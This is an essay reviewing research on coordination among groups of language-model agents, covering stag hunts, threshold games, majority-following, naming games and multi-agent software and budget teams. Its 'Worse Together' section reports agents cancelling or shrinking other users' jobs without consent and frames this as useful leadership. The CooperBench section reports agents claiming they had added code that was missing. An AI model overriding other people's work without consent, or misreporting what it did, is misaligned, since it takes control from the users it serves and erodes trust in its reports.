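Ilami and Heydari describe the agents as nearly optimal even without links, but their average score without links, 2,082, is only about halfway between the scores for all-hare and all-stag. A few bad runs probably lowered the average. If we pick one run without links and one with all 90, the run without links is slightly more likely to have the higher score, even though runs without links have a lower average. The number of links had no significant effect overall.

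The layout of the links made little difference either. Two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge scored 2,536, close to the maximum, compared with about 2,430 for the other three layouts. The difference could be chance, though it would fit the idea that small closed groups help sustain a risky choice. In the games with free-riding or congestion, the clustered layout gave the worst results.

The timing of information might matter when agents see little of each other. In groups with a budget of 25 links, the score averaged 1,857 when the links stayed the same throughout and 1,247 when the researchers provided most of the information late. The second score is lower than the agents would have earned by always hunting hare, so they failed to coordinate rather than settling on the safe equilibrium. Many must have kept hunting stag while others did not. With only 12 runs per condition, this difference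 could also be chance.

Seeing other agents did change individual choices. An agent was about 66 percentage points more likely to hunt stag if the peers it could see had all just hunted stag instead of hare, after allowing for its own last choice and the choices of the agents it couldn't see. The unseen agents' choices had almost no effect.

An agent working out the odds of success wouldn't behave this way, because one hare hunter ruins the hunt whether or not the agent can see it, and all the agents already knew how many had hunted hare. They seem to have copied their neighbours, which can spread hare hunting as easily as stag hunting.

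In pilot runs, the agents coordinated easily when the hunt needed fewer than all ten of them, so the researchers required all ten. This matches the lottery experiments with people, in which the number of members who could drop out mattered more than group size.

### Do the models follow the uniform-belief rule?

A hunt that needs all ten agents has a one-in-ten chance of success under the uniform-belief rule, the global-games assumption that every number of other risk-takers is equally likely. Hunting stag in Ilami and Heydari's game is then worth 2, compared with 12 for hunting hare. Even two agents should have chosen hare under this rule, since stag would be worth only 10.

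The rule favours the risky choice, hunting stag, in the stag hunt used in *NetworkGames* (2025). Pairs of agents with different assigned personalities played the game, and each agent got 5 if both hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter got 3 and the stag hunter got nothing.

| Game | Players | Confidence needed to take the risk | Chance of success under the rule | Rule favours | What the agents did |
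|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort, 0 or 10 (Kumar and colleagues) | 10 | 50% | 10% | effort 0 | mostly high effort |
| Stag hunt (Ilami and Heydari) | 10 | 60% | 10% | hare | mostly stag |
| Stag hunt (*NetworkGames*) | 2 | 33% | 50% | stag | stag 53% of the time |

The agents took far more risk than the rule recommends in the two large groups and less in the pairs. The models and prompts also differed, so these results don't show that agents take more risk in large groups. In the pairs, agents whose personalities emphasised feeling cooperated more than those whose personalities emphasised thinking, which suggests that a few words in the prompt can change the result.

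People don't follow the rule closely either. The participants in Frankfurt took more risk than they would have by following it. Even if a model's choices did match the rule, that wouldn't prove it held such beliefs. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) likewise treats theories of equilibrium selection in general as useful reference points for language models rather than as descriptions of how the models form beliefs.

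### Changing the group size or the safe payoff

None of the experiments described here varies both group size and the safe payoff and reports the effect of each. This is a large gap in the evidence, because the theory predicts that group size matters more when the safe choice is attractive.

Kumar and colleagues varied the total number of players from 6 to 20 and found no reliable effect. However, their estimate combines six games, so it could hide an effect in the minimum-effort game. They also varied some payoffs, but not in a way that shows how payoffs and size interact in this game.

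In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), people and models played a number-guessing game with feedback only about the group as a whole. Both did worse in larger groups, and the decline was often steeper for models. Some people kept the same guess for a whole game, especially in larger groups, which helped by leaving fewer players to adjust. No agent did this, and many agents kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to the answer.

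The task has no safe choice, so the problem was miscoordination rather than caution. The task also shows that models don't always stick to a choice. They may do so when one option is obviously best for everyone, as effort 10 is, but keep overcorrecting when the right choice depends on how everyone else adjusts.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept the group at six players and varied how attractive the safe choice was. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the total reached 120 units, players kept whatever they hadn't contributed. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability that the researchers set between 0 and 100%.

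An equal share of the target is 20 units. When the risk of losing everything is 10%, a player who gives nothing to a failing pool expects to keep 36 units, more than the 20 left after giving an equal share to a successful one. When the risk is 90%, the same player expects to keep only 4. If players could choose only between giving 20 and giving nothing, the uniform-belief rule would favour giving when the risk was above about 86%.

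The researchers tested five models that companies were using or selling in 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In groups of identical copies, all except Grok contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and Grok contributed much more. People responded to the level of risk more than most of the models did. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

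Measuring the effect of group size requires a controlled test, because separate studies can also differ in other ways. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), for example, uses a four-agent stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 3 and 0, and lets agents send a one-word message before each choice. Comparing it with the ten-agent hunt wouldn't separate the effects of group size, payoffs and communication.

Large numbers of agents sometimes choose the safe option. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated the American bank failures of March 2023 with language models as depositors. Withdrawals reached 40% at First Republic, which failed, but only 6% at a better-capitalised regional bank, which survived. Uninsured depositors withdrew more than insured ones. These differences make economic sense, but the banks differed in several ways at once, and if the episode was in a model's training data, the model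 might have repeated what happened.

### Memory, habit or belief?

High effort among copies of one model has at least three possible explanations. The models may have memorized the game from their training data, they may cooperate by default, or they may correctly expect similar partners to take the risk.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that memory explains how models play these games. Textbooks and papers contain worked solutions to famous games, so a model can recall an answer that a person would have to work out. This explanation is less convincing for the minimum-effort game. Its textbook analysis gives many equilibria, and people in the best-known experiment ended up at the lowest effort, so a model could remember either the best outcome or the collapse.

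A model can recognise a stag hunt from its training data even if the payoffs are new, so inventing payoffs doesn't rule out contamination. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own payoffs and prompts for the games and concluded that contamination wasn't a problem there. A stronger test would hide the game's structure in an ordinary task, such as ten teams deciding how thoroughly to check their parts of a product when the weakest part determines its value.

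The evidence for habit is stronger, at least in the threshold game. When Huynh and colleagues set the risk to zero, contributing could only lower a player's own payoff, whatever the others did. It couldn't help the group either, since there was no loss to prevent. Four of the five models still contributed. The researchers then used more neutral wording and told the agents that only their own final cash mattered. These are the average contributions per agent, out of 40:

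| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording alone had little effect, so most of the difference at zero risk came from stating the goal. Part of the "habit" may therefore come from the goal that models assume when the prompt doesn't give one. But even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

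Ignorance of the payoffs doesn't fully explain this behavior. When asked separately which of two strategies paid more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed correctly with the risk. Yet their contributions in the game stayed almost the same. A strong dislike of risk could explain contributing when the risk is 10%, but not when there is no risk.

In another test, five scripted partners never contributed, so the group could not reach the target. Qwen and Grok each contributed more than 11 further units after the earlier rounds had made failure certain, which no belief about their partners could justify.

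Beliefs may still matter in the minimum-effort game and the stag hunt, where expecting others to take the risk is a good reason to take it too. Kumar and colleagues found slight support for this. Prompting agents to think about the other players' reasoning moved play about 3.5% of the way from the selfish outcome to the best one, averaged over all their games. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had no effect. The agents were playing with copies of themselves, so they would usually have been right to expect high effort, but nobody asked them what they expected.

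A group that succeeds when all its members are the same model can fail when one is replaced. In Huynh and colleagues' game, six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but when Qwen took one of the six places, the group succeeded in 11 of 30 games. Gemini gave exactly its share, which left no margin, and Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude or Grok gave more than the minimum, so they could make up for Qwen's shortfall.

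The three explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test directly:

| Change to the game | Memory of a known game | Habit of cooperating | Belief that others will take the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise it as an ordinary task | choices may change | high effort continues | high effort continues |
| Make low effort best for everyone | high effort may continue | high effort continues | effort falls |
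| Add partners who visibly play safe | choices may not adjust | high effort continues | effort falls |
| Ask agents how likely the others are to take the risk | answers need not match choices | answers need not match choices | choices follow the answers |

In the ten-agent stag hunt, an agent should hunt stag only if it is at least 60% confident that all nine others will too. If it reports 30% confidence and hunts stag anyway, its reported belief is a poor explanation for its choice. Researchers would need to interpret these reports carefully, because Huynh and colleagues found that models can answer a question about payoffs correctly without acting on the answer.

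### Why agents that learn by trial and error drift to safety

Reinforcement learning can lead to the opposite tendency. An agent trained this way tries different actions and gradually favours those that have earned more. It has to keep exploring by sometimes trying an action that doesn't currently look best. When several agents learn together, each one also earns less because of the others' exploration.

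Suppose ten untrained agents play a stag hunt in which hunting hare always earns 12, and hunting stag earns 20 if all ten agents do it and nothing otherwise. If each agent begins by choosing at random with equal odds, the other nine all hunt stag in only one of every 512 rounds on average, so hunting stag earns an average of 0.04. Each agent learns to prefer hare long before it is likely to take part in a successful stag hunt.

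Agents that have already learned to hunt stag can lose the habit in a similar way. The average value of hunting stag depends on how often each of the others tries hare:

| Learners | Others try hare 5% of the time | Others try hare 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 7.7 |

Hunting stag remains much better than hunting hare when there are two learners, but with ten it is barely better if the others explore 5% of the time and much worse if they explore 10% of the time. When a learner uses only average rewards, its partners' exploration lowers its estimate of the reward for hunting stag. Once it switches to hare, hunting stag becomes even less rewarding for the rest.

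Relative overgeneralisation occurs when a learner favours an action that does fairly well with many partners over one that does best with the right partner. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier studied the underlying problem in 1998, using small cooperative games with heavy penalties for mismatched actions. They found that larger penalties made learners less likely to reach the best equilibrium. Paul Wiegand later named the problem in work on evolutionary algorithms. In an early remedy from Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller, each learner judges an action by the best result it has produced so far, so a partner's experiments don't count against that action. But this makes learners too optimistic when rewards are partly random.

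In a recent experiment, the safe choice also protected learning agents against an unreliable partner. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) used a repeated stag hunt in which two learners earned 4 each for hunting stag together, 2 for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag alone. If the partner is equally likely to choose either, stag and hare have the same expected payoff in a single round, so even slight risk aversion favours hare. Learners with little risk aversion settled on stag and earned a combined return of about 60, while strongly risk-averse ones settled on hare and earned about 20. When the researchers made a partner's behaviour less reliable, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply, while the hare hunters' returns hardly changed.

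Language models that already tend to cooperate don't start with random choices, so they may avoid the first stage of this drift. Further training in large groups could still expose them to the second stage if the agents explore often and each is rewarded only for its own result.

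## How large populations of AI agents settle on a shared choice

Agents often have to agree on a convention where neither option is safer or better, such as which of two date formats to use in a shared file. No agent has a reason to hold back, but a large group can still fail to agree, or can agree on something that none of its members would have picked alone. Researchers have tested these choices with far more agents than in any stag hunt, up to a thousand at once and many more in simulation.

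### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, tested whether language models agree when they have no reason to prefer either option and aren't told to agree. Half the agents in a group started with the opinion "k" and half with "z". At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and got no reward for agreeing. The researchers also kept swapping the two letters at random so that a preference for one letter couldn't decide the outcome.

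The state of the group is a single number, *m*:

*m* = (agents with the first opinion − agents with the second) / *N*

An even split gives 0, a 60–40 split gives 0.2, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is then close to

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and at a very high β it always sides with the majority. If 60% of the group holds an opinion, the next agent picks it with a probability of 60% when β is 1, 69% when β is 2 and 83% when β is 4.

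The formula fitted nine of the ten models. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes went against small majorities. Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. De Marzo and colleagues could therefore use known results about when such a magnet becomes ordered.

### Two thresholds

A majority grows only if it attracts a larger share of new choices than it already has. When β is 1, a 60% majority attracts just under 60% of new choices, so it can't grow. When β is below 1, majorities shrink and the group hovers around an even split. When β is above 1, a small majority grows until it levels off, at about 93% of the group when β is 1.5 and 98% when β is 2.

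Full agreement requires a higher β, and the required value rises with the size of the group. When β is fairly high, the share of dissenters settles at roughly e^(−2β), so a group of *N* agents has about *N*e^(−2β) dissenters. That number falls below one when β is above (ln *N*)/2.

| Majority force | What the group does | Time to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | hovers around an even split | grows exponentially with *N* |
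| Between 1 and about (log *N*)/2 | keeps a clear majority and some dissenters | grows exponentially with *N* |
| Above about (log *N*)/2 | agrees completely | grows with the logarithm of *N* |

Above the second threshold, the group only has to wait for a chance imbalance to grow. A group a hundred times as large typically starts with an imbalance that is proportionally a tenth as large. Because the imbalance grows at a steady percentage rate, the larger group takes only slightly longer, about one extra turn per agent when β is 3.

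Below that threshold, the group has to wait until all the usual dissenters happen to agree at once. If β is 2 and we treat the agents' choices as independent, the chance of this at any given moment is about one in three for 50 agents, one in 70 for 200 agents and one in two billion for 1,000.

### How large a group can agree

For most models, β fell as the group grew, while the β needed for full agreement rose from 1.7 for 30 agents to 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000. The critical group size is the size at which the two values are equal. De Marzo and colleagues put it at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. The results for the largest groups are based on little data, with only one run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents.

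A group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents was also allowed to split into its two camps if it failed to agree after about ten turns per agent. The resulting groups kept splitting in the same way until they were small enough to agree. One group of 25 agreed quickly.

The "human scale" in the paper's title refers to Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain about 200 relationships. Nobody gave 200 people the same list and question, so the comparison doesn't show that agents do this task better than people.

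Critical size rose steeply with a model's score on a general knowledge test, but all of these models are now old. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with the original prompt and some newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified the majority perfectly at every group size, so their groups should have no size limit. A DeepSeek chat model had a steady β of about 1.9. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, β fell as the group grew, and Itkin estimated limits of about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for each of the other two.

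These limits aren't comparable with the earlier ones because Itkin counts a group as coordinating whenever β is above 1, which is enough for a lasting majority but not for full agreement. A steady β of 1.9 allows full agreement only in groups of up to about 45. In a group of a thousand with the same β, about 97% of the agents would settle on one option, which is enough for a vote but not for a task that needs every agent.

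### Why larger groups were harder

De Marzo and colleagues attribute the falling β to the social wording of the prompt, which fits better than a loss of confidence in a large crowd. They first checked whether the models simply couldn't count, by giving them up to 501 letters, nearly evenly divided between k and z, and asking which was more common. Accuracy hardly depended on the length of the list. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which never reached agreement in groups of 50, got 80% right on the longest lists, slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o.

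When Itkin then added a sentence to the prompt giving the number of agents on each side, GPT-4o's β stopped falling and the limit on group size disappeared. Itkin concludes that the difficulty is in turning a long list into a count. But group size also made no difference when Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, as in the earlier counting test.

I think both results make sense if the models can count a long list when asked to, but don't count carefully when choosing which opinion to support. If so, the critical group size comes from lost information rather than doubt about other agents, and a developer can remove that limit by giving the models a tally.

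### Groups stuck on the option they like less

Real options are rarely as neutral as two letters. In a follow-up paper, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 50 agents a hundred pairs of opinions on topics such as environmental policy. To represent the model's own preference, they added a term *h* to the formula, so that agents respond to β(*m* + *h*) instead of β*m*.

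If agents strongly prefer one option, the group settles on it from any starting point. Agents running Gemma 3 27B always ended up supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when nearly all of them started out supporting fossil fuels. If the preference is weaker, the group can settle on the other option when enough agents start with it. Gemma groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on the first, but when 90% of agents started with the second, virtually every group stayed with it. The researchers calculated that the outcome depended on the starting split in this way for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma and about 30% with ChatGPT.

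A group can also stay in such a state after the cause has gone. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported the less favoured opinion, waited until the others adopted it, and then removed the 35. The remaining 50 kept the new opinion, even though they had no memory, because each saw a list in which nearly everyone held it. The researchers warn that small numbers of hostile agents could shift a group in this way, although the added agents in this example made up 41% of the enlarged group.

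Agents that argue with each other seem to behave similarly. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied over 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages about mathematics questions and political statements. A related model from physics predicted how their opinions changed. On the mathematics questions, agents with the right answer influenced the others most, so discussion improved accuracy, a protection that a list of bare opinions doesn't offer.

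### The naming game

In most large systems, no agent can see what all the others are doing. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the naming game, in which agents meet only in pairs. Two random agents each choose one of two words at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five meetings, including what its partner chose, and the prompt doesn't mention a wider population.

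Running a language model for every choice of ten thousand agents would take a great deal of computation. Each meeting has four possible results for an agent, so there are only 1,365 possible memories of up to five meetings. Flint and colleagues made a table of how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory. They then simulated the agents using the probabilities in the table, and confirmed that the results closely matched runs with the actual models.

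Nearly all populations agreed, whatever their size. What changed with size was how predictable the outcome became. GPT-4o had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but its populations leaned towards "African":

| Agents | Chance of agreeing on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% |

In a small population, chance in the first few meetings can decide which word the agents settle on. If three agents choose at random, the share choosing a given word typically differs from one half by 29 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for a thousand agents. In larger populations, chance matters less and the result depends more on how the model responds to the contents of its memory. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000,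 for Qwen's QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White".

The certain outcome isn't always the word a single agent would choose. Llama 3.1 agents with no history preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended towards "gay". A model can favour one word at first and still respond more strongly to successful matches on the other. In their title, Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean this difference between individual and group choices, not a conflict with human values. Four models had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", but their populations split two against two. Testing a single agent is therefore a poor guide to what a population will do.

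Populations usually reached agreement, but large Llama populations could stay split forever between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", because the model's responses kept moving them away from consensus.

Larger group size hindered agreement in the first experiment but made it predictable in this one, probably because of how much each agent has to read. De Marzo and colleagues' agents read a list that grows with the group, while an agent in the naming game reads about at most five past meetings, even in a population of ten thousand.

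### When everyone moves at once

De Marzo and colleagues' agents also had the advantage of choosing one at a time, so the other agents' choices didn't change while each was deciding. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), all the agents chose at the same time. Each started with a random whole number up to 50. In every round, every agent proposed a number, gave its reasons and voted on whether to stop. The group succeeded if it stopped when all the agents agreed on one of the starting numbers.

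Groups of 4 succeeded in 47% of runs and groups of 16 in 33%. Most of the failed groups ran out of time after 50 rounds. The models were small, and the larger one, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67% of runs, compared with 16% for Qwen3-8B. Telling the larger model that some agents might be malicious cut success from 75% to 59%, although none were. Of all the results in these experiments, this comes closest to showing that doubt about other agents affects coordination, and it appeared in a task where no agent could lose anything by agreeing.

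The number-guessing game in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, called Group Binary Search, is harder still because the players can't see each other's choices. Each of 2 to 17 players picks a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target between 51 and 100. After each round the group learns either the exact error, such as "too low by 25", or only its direction. It has 15 rounds. These are the shares of games that people solved, and that groups of identical agents solved when they reasoned step by step:

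| Players | Exact error: 2–3 players | 4–7 | 10–17 | Direction only: 2–3 players | 4–7 | 10–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 64% | 50% | 86% | 48% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 80% | 30% | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 72% | 45% | 95% | 56% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 12% | 0% | 89% | 56% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 | 48% | 4% | 5% | 95% | 76% | 15% |

All four models did better than people in groups of up to seven when the feedback gave only the direction of the error. Surprisingly, more precise feedback hurt two of the models badly. Llama 3.3, in groups of four to seven, solved 76% of games when given only the direction and 4% when given the exact error.

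Overcorrection probably explains much of this. If ten agents are told that the total is 20 too low and each adds 20, the total becomes 180 too high. On average, groups of people corrected about 77% of an error in the next round, while groups of agents corrected about 139% and so overshot.

The last step is hard even for careful players. When the total is 1 too low, exactly one player has to add 1 while the others keep their guesses the same. Copies of a model sometimes made identical guesses, so they could all add 1 at once. If ten players each decided at random whether to add 1, their best strategy would be to add it with a probability of one in ten, and even then exactly one player would do so only 39% of the time.

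In the largest groups, 19% of the human players kept the same number for an entire game, compared with 4% in the smallest. People also tended to get faster from one game to the next, while the agents mostly didn't. Mixing different models made the guesses more varied but didn't help, because the agents also had to use their differences to complement one another.

Training can remove a model's habit of switching. When Qwen2.5-14B was rewarded for keeping its previous number when that was sensible, it went from almost never doing so to almost always. Groups did best between these extremes, as one would expect, because a group in which nobody switches can't correct anything. The table covers only 20 games per condition for the largest groups. All the models in it are old, so newer ones may handle the game better.

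### If the better choice is risky

None of these tasks has a safe option, meaning one that rewards an agent whatever the others choose. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself", and that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. That seems likely when agents are rewarded for matching. A stag hunt also rewards an agent that leaves the majority for the safe option, which could make coordination harder.

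It matters a great deal whether agents would keep following the majority when doing so lowers their payoff. If 80% of a large group started at high effort in a minimum-effort game with two effort levels, agents that followed the majority with a β of 2 would choose high effort 92% of the time in the next round, and the share would keep rising. Groups of people that start at 80% usually fall to low effort instead. But following the majority would also trap the agents at low effort if only 40% started high, just as it trapped agents into supporting an opinion they didn't favour.

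There is a little evidence that the habit survives, since the agents in Ilami and Heydari's stag hunt copied the peers they could see.

The critical group sizes don't measure this kind of risk. An agent that loses track of a long list may fail to reach a convention but still hunt stag every time. Another may count the list perfectly and stop hunting stag because it sees a single hare hunter there.

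Flint and colleagues' method could test the risky case with relatively few model queries. In a minimum-effort game with two levels, an agent that is told only the group's lowest effort can see three outcomes in a round: it chose high and so did everyone else, it chose high and someone else didn't, or it chose low. There are therefore only 364 possible memories of up to five rounds. Researchers could record a model's response to each one, repeat this for several group sizes and effort costs, and then simulate groups of two, fifteen or a thousand to see when agents stop choosing high effort.

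## What happens to working teams of AI agents as they grow

Agents that write software, share a budget or prove theorems have no payoff table and often no clearly safe option. When a larger team does worse, researchers have to work out why from messages and logs. So far, several teams have got worse as they grew, but one team of a thousand agents finished a very hard job in little more than a day.

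### Swarms building a game

Anthropic gave its swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it.

Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their pull requests. The drop was steep for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose 80-agent swarms opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The number of pairs of agents whose changes might conflict grows quickly, from 45 with 10 agents to 3,160 with 80.

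Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but they did so by hardly working together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its files, so its changes had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files more and still merged a high proportion of their changes.

Agents avoid conflicts by keeping to separate files, but someone still has to make the pieces work together. Every model produced bad games, which didn't run at a speed suited to human players and had confusing interfaces. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games. The share of merged changes therefore measures how smoothly code reached the shared codebase, not how good the product was.

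Anthropic also tried three prompts: one told the agents to form teams, another listed which teams to form, and the third made a single agent the chief executive. Results differed little between the prompts, so putting one agent in charge isn't always enough to make a group coordinate well.

The 45 agents that hunted for security flaws had work that was much easier to divide. Anthropic also assigned independent agents to particular parts of the same software, and they found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens (the units of text that language models process). The coordinating agents found 266 using 27 million. About half of those were outside the parts assigned to the independent agents, and in the places both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Coordination did no visible harm, and it let the agents specialise and choose where to search. But Anthropic reports results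 for only one team size.

### One budget, many users

The agents in those swarms all worked for the same user, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives each agent a different user. In its main experiment, 4, 8 or 16 researchers each hand an agent a queue of computing jobs to run overnight. All the jobs draw on one token budget, which is too small to run them all. The agents can message each other, and any of them can cancel any job. A team's score is the value of the jobs it finishes, as a percentage of what the best possible plan would achieve.

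In one scenario, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. The jobs start automatically and together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so if nobody steps in, the budget runs out after a little over five hours. Each user's jobs need about fifteen hours, so hardly anything would finish.

A sensible plan is fairly easy to find. One user says her project can wait until Friday, and another says to drop as many of his routine checks as necessary. Postponing the project, dropping the checks and cutting the less useful half of a third user's runs would reduce the total to 99 million tokens.

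Across all scenarios, teams whose agents could message each other reached on average 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5. A single agent serving every user reached 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5, while teams whose agents couldn't message each other reached 7% and 2%.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing at all. The share that ever tried to change anything was:

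| Model | Teams of 4 | Teams of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82% | 25% |

When the team became four times as large, the number of active agents stayed roughly the same, falling from 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and rising from 3.3 to 4.0 for GPT-5.6-sol.

Some of the drop in results could come from differences between the scenarios rather than from group size. The researchers used ten scenarios with four users, eight with eight users and seven with sixteen, and the jobs and budgets differed between them. However, the single agent faced the same scenarios, and its lead over the teams was clearest with eight and sixteen users, so harder scenarios probably don't explain the whole decline.

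Paliskara and colleagues also found that the low-scoring large teams had fewer agents that acted, took their first action later and, above all, spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. These are associations, and they could partly reflect the same differences between scenarios.

Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while agents running Opus 5 never did. Teams usually scored higher in runs where this happened than in runs of the same scenario where it didn't, which supports the idea that someone needed to take charge and make cuts.

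### Two programmers, one codebase

Even two agents can do worse than one. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks in which two agents each add a different feature to the same software. The features are compatible but usually require edits to overlapping code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two copies and test both features.

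Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that wrote both features. Messages between the agents reduced editing conflicts but didn't significantly improve the success rate, although some agents spent up to 20% of their steps on them. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

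In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent brought its own feature, as in the main experiment, part of this drop is expected because more features had to work. If features succeed independently, a 68.6% success rate for two means that each works about 83% of the time. Three would then all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual results were lower, so the larger groups seem to have had some extra trouble, but it may account for only about half of the drop.

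The researchers examined 50 failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting that it had added a check that was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

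Whether a team beats a single agent depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The teams either worked independently, discussed the task as peers, reported to a lead agent or combined a lead with discussion. Teams and single agents got the same total amount of computation, so each team member could take fewer steps. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives average success rates from which the following figures come:

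| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, and a lead can combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafts a wall by looking up the recipe and placing the materials. The teams split this work among one agent that looked up the recipe, one that checked the inventory and one that did the crafting. Every agent could already see the inventory, so the teams used much of their limited computation on messages they didn't need.

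Kim and colleagues propose that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a set of tasks. They report that this rule was right in 94% of test cases on the software and command-line tasks, but they describe it as a practical guide, not a universal principle. The office tasks are an exception, since a team did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

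The number of agents had no significant effect of its own. But the teams had at most four members and the models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about whether fifty agents do worse than five.

### How much a larger team can gain

Computer scientists have long studied how to split a job between many machines. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, argue that teams of agents face the same limits. The best known is Amdahl's law, which gives the greatest possible speed-up when only part of a job can be divided:

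speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel and *n* is the number of agents. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and nine hours of that work can be divided among several agents. Five agents need 1 + 9/5 hours, or 2.8 hours, which is 3.6 times as fast as one agent. A thousand agents finish the divisible work in 32 seconds but still need an hour for the rest, so they are only 9.9 times as fast.

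| Share that can be divided | 5 agents | 80 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
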